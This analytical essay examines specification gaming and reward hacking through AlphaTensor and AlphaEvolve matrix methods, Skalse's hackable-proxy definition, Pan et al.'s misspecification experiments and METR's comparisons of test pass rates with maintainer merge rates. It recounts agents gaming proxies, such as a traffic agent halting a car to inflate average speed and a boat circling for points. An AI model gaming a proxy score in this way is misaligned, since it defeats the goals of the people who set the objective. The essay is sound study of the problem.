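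AlphaEvolve's method with 48 multiplications is a less clear case. Novikov and colleagues present it under the heading "Faster matrix multiplication" and write that developing faster algorithms requires finding ones with few multiplications, but they don't report its running time. Other researchers are still working on its speed. *Fast matrix multiplication via recursive ⟨4x4x4:48⟩ algorithms into practice* (2026) reduces the number of other operations to 204, from 230 or more in the first rational version. Going by leading terms alone, the method now needs fewer operations than Winograd's variant for matrices with more than about a million rows, down from over a billion. The paper leaves experiments on the practical benefits to future work. If the goal was practical speed, nobody has yet shown whether AlphaEvolve's method can achieve it.

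### Does the designer have to be surprised?

OpenAI called the boat's circling "unexpected", but behavior doesn't seem to have to be surprising to count as specification gaming. If someone who had read the article trained the boat again and it circled the same lagoon, the race would still be unfinished.

A surprising solution isn't necessarily specification gaming either. When the program AlphaGo played Move 37 against the Go champion Lee Sedol, it surprised experts, but the move was excellent. Krakovna and colleagues place Move 37 and the flipped Lego block at opposite ends of a spectrum and say there is no objective way to distinguish between such solutions. This seems too pessimistic when only one designer's goal matters, since anybody who wanted a stack of blocks can see that a flipped block isn't one. Their claim is more plausible for a matrix method that thousands of people might use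 for different purposes.

What designers know is still evidence of what they intend. A designer who knows that circling earns the most points and uses the score anyway may only want to test how well an agent can maximise a score. Krakovna and colleagues write that exploiting a loophole is a good sign when that is the purpose. Fawzi and colleagues knew that their score left out stability, which suggests that those runs were not aimed at accuracy.

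*Specification gaming examples in AI* uses the term more narrowly, for behaviours that are "clearly hacks, not just suboptimal solutions". A matrix method with a large growth factor is suboptimal for some users, but it is hard to call it a hack because it gives the right product in exact arithmetic and often a good approximation in floating point.

### Is ignoring a quantity enough?

Under Krakovna and colleagues' definition, a search can game its objective without making anything worse, since failing to achieve the intended outcome is enough. Formal definitions usually require the true reward to fall. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a proxy *hackable* if some change raises it while lowering the true reward. Let J₁ be the true reward and J₂ the proxy. The proxy is hackable if there are two candidates π and π′ such that

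J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

In their paper, the candidates are policies (rules for choosing actions), but the definition also applies to matrix methods. Suppose a user wants to minimize the number of multiplications plus 0.1 times the growth factor, so a lower total means a higher true reward.

| Method for 4×4 matrices | Multiplications | Growth factor | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strassen's, twice, with swapped halves | 49 | 96 | 58.6 |
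| More accurate rational version | 48 | 148 | 62.8 |
| Strassen's, twice | 49 | 144 | 63.4 |
| First rational version | 48 | 288 | 76.8 |

Switching from Strassen's method with swapped halves to the more accurate rational version saves a multiplication but raises the true cost by 4.2. One such pair of methods is enough to make the number of multiplications a hackable proxy for this user, even though switching to the rational version from the ordinary version of Strassen's method would reduce both the number of multiplications and the true cost.

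The two methods in a bad pair must have different scores. AlphaTensor's methods with 49 multiplications all have the same score, so no two of them form a bad pair, even though their growth factors of 136 to 1,046 give them true costs from 62.6 to 153.6. By this definition, ignoring accuracy when choosing among tied methods is not enough to make a proxy hackable.

Users who care less about accuracy have the same problem with a different pair of methods. With a weight of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the more accurate rational version scores better than Strassen's method with swapped halves (49.48 against 49.96), but the first rational version still scores worse (50.88). For any smaller weight λ, a change of coordinates can give a method with 48 multiplications a growth factor above 96 + 1/λ, which makes it score worse than Strassen's method with swapped halves. The number of multiplications is therefore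 hackable for anyone who gives accuracy any weight.

A designer can avoid this by limiting the candidates. If every coefficient is between −2 and 2 and a method has at most 125 multiplications, the growth factor can't exceed 125 × 2 × 32 × 32 = 256,000. The proxy is then unhackable for a user whose λ is below 1/256,000, because for that user saving one multiplication outweighs any possible loss of accuracy. But few people who care about accuracy would have a λ that small.

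Skalse and colleagues make the same point with a cleaning robot. Suppose a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen are each worth 1. A reward for only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, because any increase in it is worth at least as much as the kitchen. A reward for only the attic is hackable, because the robot would score higher by cleaning the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which are worth more together. A reward can safely leave things out if their combined value is no greater than the value of any single thing it includes.

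### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The definition is even easier to meet if a candidate can involve chance. One example uses a weight of 0.01 and the first three methods in this table.

| Method | Multiplications | Growth factor | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoolbook | 64 | 4 | 64.04 |
| Winograd's variant, twice | 49 | 324 | 52.24 |
| More accurate rational version | 48 | 148 | 49.48 |
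| Random choice: rational version 90% of the time, schoolbook 10% | 49.6 on average | | 50.94 on average |

Among the three fixed methods, those with fewer multiplications also have a lower true cost. But switching from the random choice to Winograd's variant reduces the average number of multiplications from 49.6 to 49 while raising the true cost from 50.94 to 52.24.

This happens because Winograd's variant is about 94% of the way from the schoolbook method to the rational version in multiplications, but only 81% of the way in true cost. If a random mixture of the other two methods uses the rational version between 81% and 94% of the time, the proxy and the true reward rank that mixture and Winograd's variant in opposite orders. This can be avoided only if every candidate is equally far along both scales, in which case the proxy ranks everything exactly as the true reward does.

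Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If the candidates include all policies that can choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks them exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same value. The same holds if the candidates are limited to policies that score close to the best possible. For any finite set of policies, however, some unhackable proxy varies between policies and ranks them differently from the true reward.

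Almost every proxy meets this definition, so we learn little about AlphaTensor in particular by applying it. Skalse and colleagues call the definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy need not lead to hacking. A pair of candidates that makes a proxy hackable may include one that no search would ever reach.

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition that depends on what the optimisation produces. The proxy has to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, and hacking occurs when optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. A correlation can't be calculated from a single matrix method, but true costs can still be compared. With a weight of 0.1 and Strassen's method applied twice as the base, the first rational version counts as hacking because its true cost is 76.8, against 63.4 for the base. The more accurate version costs 62.8,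 so it doesn't. If the base is the version with swapped halves, both count as hacking. For AlphaTensor's methods with 49 multiplications, the answer depends on which of the tied methods someone picks.

Whether this counts as specification gaming also depends on how one measures accuracy. If the growth factor uses square roots of sums of squares, Dumas and colleagues' figures put the true objective, where lower is better, at 53.7 for Strassen's method applied twice, 51.8 for the first rational version, and 50.5 for the more accurate one. Neither version is therefore hacking relative to Strassen's method.

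### Did pressure on the score cause the gap?

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested the effect of optimization pressure directly. They built nine flawed proxies for simulations of traffic, an epidemic, blood glucose control and an Atari game, and trained agents of different sizes on them. They sorted the proxies into three kinds, and each kind has a counterpart in searches for matrix methods.

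| Kind of flaw | Example in the simulations | Counterpart in matrix multiplication | Proxies for which the true reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Misweighting*: the right quantities with the wrong weights | Too small a penalty for changing lanes | A poor balance between running time and number of multiplications | 1 of 4 |
| *Ontological*: another quantity stands in for the same idea | Average speed instead of commuting time | Number of multiplications instead of running time | 3 of 4 |
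| *Scope*: the right quantity over too small a range | Speed measured only near a merge | Running time at one matrix size on one chip | 1 of 1 |

Pan and colleagues classify an epidemic proxy that ignores political cost as ontological, although one could also describe the missing quantity as having a weight of zero. AlphaTensor's omission of rounding error is similar. Nine proxies are too few to show which kind of flaw is most dangerous, especially since Pan and colleagues constructed them for their study.

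In one traffic simulation, an agent controlled a car joining a motorway and was rewarded for a high average speed. Smaller networks merged the car, which slowed the other cars a little, while larger networks stopped it on the slip road. Stopping it raised the average speed, because the many cars on the motorway no longer had to slow down, but it also raised the average commuting time, because the stopped car never got anywhere. Stronger optimisation of the same score made the outcome worse, which fits the pressure premise.

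For matrix methods, the evidence is mixed. In the earlier comparison of 4×4 methods, the lowest growth factor rises as the number of multiplications falls, which fits the premise. But Dumas and colleagues reduced the first rational version's growth factor from 288 to 148 without adding a multiplication. The first rational version's growth factor was 192 higher than that of Strassen's method with swapped halves, so an unlucky choice of coordinates accounts for 140 of that difference and saving a multiplication for at most 52.

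Nor did anything push AlphaTensor towards the less accurate of its tied methods, whereas the boat had a reason to circle.

### Three versions of one result

Suppose a search scored only by the number of multiplications returns the first rational version, which uses 48 multiplications and has a growth factor of 288. The search, the score and the method are the same in all three stories below.

- **The researchers know about the gap.** They write that they wanted the lowest possible number of multiplications and did not examine accuracy. They got what they intended, so this isn't gaming. If an engineer then uses the method in a program that needs accurate small entries, the engineer has made a mistake.
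- **The researchers don't know.** They think the exact check makes the method a safe replacement for the routine in their software library. They install it, and their users' results become less accurate. This resembles the boat race, where OpenAI assumed that points reflected finishing.
- **The researchers know, but they announce the larger goal.** Their press release says that they have found a better way to multiply matrices on computers, and it doesn't mention accuracy or running time.

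In the third story, the search found what the researchers asked for, so it is hard to say that the fault lies in the search. But many readers will judge the announcement by whether the record is real, because that is easy to check. The researchers pass this test without delivering the better computation that the readers care about. This is the same pattern as in the boat race, except that the researchers who chose and advertised the score are doing the gaming, and the readers are in the designers' place.

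Researchers already apply the idea of specification gaming to people. Skalse and colleagues' opening examples include universities that reject the most qualified applicants to look selective and improve their ratings. The term is more useful than "exaggeration" if people choose or describe scores in a certain way because that earns them attention or funding. One overstated headline doesn't establish that, since its writer may just have been careless.

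The stories differ only in what people knew and said, so the search and its output alone are not enough to determine whether a result is specification gaming.

### What the announcements claimed

DeepMind (2022) announced that AlphaTensor "sheds light on" a 50-year-old open question about the fastest way to multiply two matrices, and VentureBeat's *DeepMind unveils first AI to discover faster matrix multiplication algorithms* repeated this the same day. In the subfield devoted to the exponent, which Quanta Magazine's *AI Reveals New Possibilities in Matrix Multiplication* describes, "fastest" refers to the number of steps. The announcement was accurate in that sense, but it was easy to misread because many readers take "fastest" to mean taking the least time. AlphaTensor's measured speed-ups also supported this everyday sense, at least on two chips.

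Davis is harsher about AlphaEvolve. He objects to the phrase "scientific and algorithmic discovery" in the paper's title because he sees no evidence that AlphaEvolve will be useful in science outside mathematics. He calls *Nature*'s headline about a "general-purpose science AI" the "exact opposite of the truth", since AlphaEvolve can handle only a narrow range of problems.

Novikov and colleagues concede much of this. They write that AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator, and that in the natural sciences people can simulate or automate only some experiments. They also state in the abstract that the 48-multiplication method is for complex-valued matrices. They promise more in the title than in the text, so this is a mild form of the third story. The *Nature* headline goes much further, but AlphaEvolve's designers didn't write it.

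Davis also complains that, of more than 50 problems, the AlphaEvolve team described only the 13 on which it had improved the best known result. A reader can check that each record is genuine and still get a wrong impression of how often AlphaEvolve succeeds. The later study of 67 problems by Georgiev and colleagues largely answered this complaint by including problems where AlphaEvolve fell short.

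### Honest work on a smaller problem

Others would say that none of this is gaming. People had counted multiplications for decades before AlphaTensor, using a clear definition and making no claims about rounding error. Researchers often solve one part of a problem and leave the rest to others, and Dumas and colleagues later improved the accuracy of AlphaEvolve's method.

Strassen's method from 1969 supports the view that AlphaTensor didn't game its objective. His method also saves multiplications, uses more additions and gives up the entrywise error bound. Having a machine do the search doesn't change what the result leaves out, so if AlphaTensor gamed its objective by ignoring additions and numerical error, Strassen did too, and hardly anybody would describe his work that way.

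The choice between these views affects who should do something about the gap.

| View | Who should act | What they should do |
|---|---|---|
| The search gamed its score | The designers of the search | Add the missing quantity to the score or set a limit on it, and test the result on something the search never used |
| The gaming happened in the choice or advertising of the score | Researchers, press offices and journalists | Name the score in the headline, report what it leaves out and publish the failures |
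| It was honest work on a smaller problem | People who use or build on the result | Measure speed and accuracy for their own purpose before replacing an existing method |

For AlphaTensor, the third view fits best. Its designers named the main omissions and ran separate searches for speed. Adding accuracy to its reward would help someone who wants an accurate method, but would be the wrong change for someone who wants to know the smallest possible number of multiplications. A more modest heading would have fixed most of the problem with AlphaEvolve's 48-multiplication method, without any change to the search.

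Responsibility can also shift after publication. When the maintainers of a software library consider adopting a new routine for all users, they become responsible for its accuracy and speed, because those users may never learn which method the library uses.

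## Whether research drifts toward what can be checked exactly

Research as a whole could neglect questions that have no convenient score, even if every team does honest work on its own smaller problem. When only some tasks can be checked easily and exactly, effort, training and credit may move to those tasks, even when others matter more.

### An agent with several tasks

Economists studied this problem in workplaces long before it was applied to AI. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) tried to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage, even where an employer could measure output and pay for it. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers based on their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected this to make teachers work harder, while opponents expected teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't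 cover.

In the model, an agent divides effort t among several tasks at a personal cost C(t), and the employer gains B(t). The employer sees only signals of the effort, which may contain random errors. Pay consists of a base wage plus bonuses α on those signals. The best contract makes the following as large as possible, given that the agent will choose whatever effort suits them under it:

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα

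r is the agent's dislike of risk, and Σ describes the errors in the signals. The last term is the cost of making the agent's pay depend on luck. For a single measured task, it is ½ r α²σ², where σ² is the variance of the error. An exact check makes σ zero, which would remove the main argument against a large bonus in a job with one task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when several tasks compete for the agent's time, the case for rewarding one weakens as the others become harder to measure.

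Suppose a mathematician spends t₁ hours a week on breaking records, which a computer can check, and t₂ hours on explaining why the records hold, which nobody can measure. The work is worth 10√t₁ + 20√t₂. She doesn't mind how she divides her time, but working T hours in total costs her ½(T − 10)², so she prefers to work ten. On a fixed salary, she can divide those ten hours in the most valuable way, with two on records and eight on explanation. A bonus of α per hour spent on records gives her a reason to spend all her time on them, and to keep working until one more hour costs her α, so T = 10 + α.

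| Pay | Hours on records | Hours on explanation | Value of the work minus her cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed salary | 2 | 8 | 70.7 |
| Bonus of 0.01 on records | 10.01 | 0 | 31.6 |
| Bonus of 1 on records | 11 | 0 | 32.7 |
| Bonus of 2 on records | 12 | 0 | 32.6 |
| Bonus of 2 on both, if both were measurable | 2.4 | 9.6 | 75.5 |

The bonus makes her work longer and produce more valid records, but the total value falls by more than half. Even a tiny bonus does this, because she has no preference between the tasks. Someone who enjoyed explaining would shift more gradually.

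But spending more time on records can be the right choice. Suppose new software makes each hour of record-breaking four times as productive. The work is then worth 20√t₁ + 20√t₂, and the best division is five hours each. Moving from two hours to five is a sensible response to the better tool, and only a move beyond five is harmful drift. So a rising share of checkable work doesn't by itself show harmful drift.

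The conclusion also depends on how much the measured task, work on records, contributes to the unmeasured one, explanation. If an hour on records contributes as much to explanation as half an hour of explaining, a bonus of 1 gives a total of 79.6, compared with 77.5 for the fixed salary. If it contributes only as much as a quarter of an hour, the fixed salary gives 73.0 and every bonus gives 67.6 or less.

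Holmstrom and Milgrom also find that an employer who can divide the work should give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure, with strong incentives, and give another worker the rest. VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm* illustrates this with two teachers, one who earns bonuses for mathematics test scores and one who receives a salary.

### Training on answers that a program can check

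Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works rather like the bonus. A language model writes many answers to a problem, a program checks each one, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that passed. AlphaTensor also learned from exact scores, but it only had to play one kind of game. Developers train a general-purpose model on checkable problems in mathematics and programming, but people then use it for many other kinds of work.

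In 2025 the AI researcher Jason Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that help:

- everyone agrees on what a good solution is
- checking a solution takes seconds
- a computer can check many solutions at once
- the result of the check is closely tied to the quality of the solution
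- the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them.

He expects AI to solve any solvable problem with all five within a few years. One of his examples is finding the smallest hexagon that holds 11 hexagons of side length one, a problem AlphaEvolve worked on. By contrast, anyone can propose a new diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

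Andrej Karpathy, quoted in Willison (2025), calls verifiability the "most predictive feature" for whether a neural network can learn to do a task well, because it determines how much the network can practise the task.

Of Wei's five properties, the fourth is the problem for proxies. The number of multiplications in a matrix method clearly has the other four, but it has the fourth only if the goal is to find the rank. Where only a proxy is easy to check, Wei's argument gives a reason to expect AI to get very good at the proxy, but not necessarily to master the task.

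His evidence is also weaker than it looks. He points out that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, and that nearly all the popular ones have the first four properties. But he adds that a benchmark without those properties would struggle to become popular. So there are few hard-to-check benchmarks to compare with, and AI might have improved just as quickly on those.

### Passing the tests and getting merged

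Programming allows a better comparison, because automated tests and human reviewers can grade the same piece of work. In an open-source project, a programmer proposes a change to the code as a *pull request*, and the project's maintainers either merge it into the main version or ask for changes. Automated tests check whether the new code behaves correctly on chosen inputs, while maintainers also care whether others can read, document and build on it.

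The evaluation organisation METR compared the two grades in two studies. In the first, *Research Update* (2025), researchers gave 18 real tasks from two large projects to an agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken the maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent passed the tests in 38% of its attempts, plus or minus 19 points. It couldn't see the tests, so it had little chance to tailor its code to them.

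METR's researchers then read 15 of the submissions. Four had passed the tests, but none of the 15 was ready to merge.

| Problem | Of the 11 that failed the tests | Of the 4 that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Core function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Missing or poor documentation | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting or typing errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other problems with code quality | 64% | 50% |

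Except in the first row, passing submissions had problems about as often as failing ones. This suggests that passing the tests is a weak sign of the other qualities, but only four submissions passed, so each one changes a figure by 25 percentage points. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing submission, about a third of the time the whole task had taken. The agent's work could therefore still have been useful.

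The second study, METR (2026), is larger and more convincing. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests without being told whether each came from an AI or a person. The five models ranged from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The 95 tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a popular benchmark that grades code with automated tests.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so that a model with a raw rate of 34% scored 50%. Merge rates were 35 points below test pass rates before this adjustment and 24 points below after it, with a standard error of 2.7 on the adjusted gap. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

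The 68% figure also helps explain why people like automated tests. The maintainers turned down nearly a third of the code that their own projects had once accepted, whereas a test normally gives the same result every time for the same code. Replacing tests with human judgement would bring the score closer to the goal but make it much noisier.

OpenAI warns that tests from pull requests can also be too strict, because their writers wanted to validate one particular change, not every acceptable solution. Such strictness doesn't seem to have affected METR's result much. When maintainers looked at AI changes that had failed the tests, they found good ones for only 1 of 27 tasks.

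METR does not present the gap as a limit on what AI can do. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise their work after a review. Some rejections were for style problems that better instructions might have prevented. The newest model in the study is also more than a year old.

### Does the skill carry over?

Merge rates rose along with test results, though they should have stayed flat if training on checkable tasks improved nothing else. There is strong evidence of a gap between the two, but only weak evidence that it was growing. METR estimates that merge rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test results, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In one of the three projects, merge rates rose faster than test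 results.

The details also suggest some progress on qualities that the tests don't measure. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, many submissions went from failing the tests to failing only on code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet then improved on Claude 4 Opus mainly in code quality.

That may mean skill carried over from checkable tasks, or that Anthropic, which makes both models, trained them for code quality in some other way. METR compared finished models, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. One other way to train for quality, which METR raises in its 2025 study, is to have a language model judge the qualities that tests miss. Developers could then reward documentation or readable code, but the check would no longer be exact.

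### Mathematics as a test of the claim

Mathematics at first seemed to fit the claim well. AlphaEvolve needs an automatic scorer, so its users have to choose problems for which they can write one. Epoch AI also selected the set of open problems in *FrontierMath* so that a program can check any proposed solution, and it sells access to these programs.

One of these problems is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668. This is a table of 1s and −1s, with 668 rows and 668 columns, in which any two different rows agree in exactly half of their positions. To check a proposed table, a computer would need to compare only 222,778 pairs of rows. Mathematicians would also like to know whether such a table exists for every multiple of 4, but finding one table could not prove that.

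As late as August 2026, Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* reported that AI's greatest successes in mathematics had come from Erdős's problems. A reader could reasonably have concluded that AI was good at a special kind of question and that attention was shifting toward questions of that kind.

The autumn's results make that view much harder to believe. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) reports that 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics were resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. The problems are ranked by how often papers mention them, so the ranking doesn't depend on whether a problem suits a machine.

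djbinder also looked at how AI solved the problems. If it succeeded mainly by searching for objects that a computer can score, counterexamples should make up an unusually large share of its results. Among the 300 most-discussed problems, they made up about a fifth of AI's results, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, found a similar share in OpenAI's October collection, where 78 of 372 results, or 21%, are counterexamples.

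These shares are only a rough test, because a counterexample isn't always easy to check and some results of other kinds begin with a scored search. They are still good evidence against the narrow claim that AI can do only the kind of mathematics that AlphaEvolve does. The proof that ω cannot be below 9/4 is also evidence against it, since scoring constructions could not have produced a lower bound.

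Part of the explanation is that proof checkers have greatly widened what a computer can check. One of the October results is a 199-page proof that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement takes only nine lines of Lean and uses a standard definition of the function. A person can read those lines and the definitions behind them, instead of 199 pages, to learn what the computer has checked.

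The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Pagel (2026), in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*, reports that its formal proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean. Neither theorem had a natural score for ranking half-finished attempts, the way cap sets can be ranked by their number of points. But Wei's fifth property is less restrictive than it sounds because, as he notes, developers can average results over many problems to get a smooth measure of progress, even if each proof simply passes or fails.

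Only 42% of AI's successful results in October had a complete formal proof in Lean when Leech and colleagues counted, so a model can evidently solve many problems before anybody has formalised the answer.

None of this refutes a broader version of the claim. A proof checker makes theorems checkable, but not the rest of mathematics. Leech and colleagues describe individual results by their significance, originality and practical use, whether they enable further work, and whether somebody has formalised them. A computer can settle only the last of these exactly. djbinder's list has the same limitation, because it can include only problems that somebody has already turned into definite questions. Work such as finding a better definition or noticing a connection between two subjects may never appear on a list of open problems.

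### Two kinds of drift

AI can become better at checkable problems than at others, and people can shift their work toward checkable problems. Either can happen without the other, so the two need different evidence.

| Question | Data that would help answer it | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Is AI improving faster on checkable work? | Tests and blind reviews of the same work, over several generations of models | Reviewers may change their standards as they see more AI work |
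| Does training with verifiable rewards cause this? | Two copies of a model, one with extra training of this kind, compared on tasks that have no checker | The extra training may also make answers longer or more confident, which can sway reviewers |
| Are people moving to checkable questions? | Working hours, grants and thesis topics before and after a checker becomes available, compared with fields that have none | The number of papers can rise because AI writes more of them, even if nobody changes topic |
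| Are they moving further than they should? | Experts' rankings of questions, made before the checker arrived | The rankings may already favour questions with a clear answer |

METR's studies give some evidence on the first question, though for now they show a gap more clearly than a trend. djbinder's count does too, but only within mathematics. It can't be used to answer the third question, because people chose and discussed those problems over many years, mostly before AI could solve them. Even if every mathematician switched to checkable questions tomorrow, the ranking would barely change at first.

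There is less evidence about what people choose, but credit in mathematics favoured theorems well before AI. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the former mathematician David Bessis (2026) describes announcing what he considers his best theorem in a remark on the last slide of a talk. He was leaving research and never wrote out the proof. He had hoped a younger mathematician would develop the theorem into a broader theory, but came to think that by claiming the result he had "killed the incentive for anyone to write it up". The credit for being first was already taken, and only the work of explaining the theorem remained.

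This is one person's account of one theorem, but it fits Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, in which people neglect the work that earns them nothing. AI could make the problem worse if universities keep rewarding theorems, because mathematicians would have to compete with machines at producing them. AI could also ease the problem, because a university would gain less from paying people to prove theorems if machines could supply them easily. It could instead pay a salary, much like the second teacher's, for explaining results and choosing questions. Hiring and grant decisions over the next few years should give an early indication of which is happening, if somebody records how much of each applicant's work was proving theorems and how much was explaining results or choosing questions.
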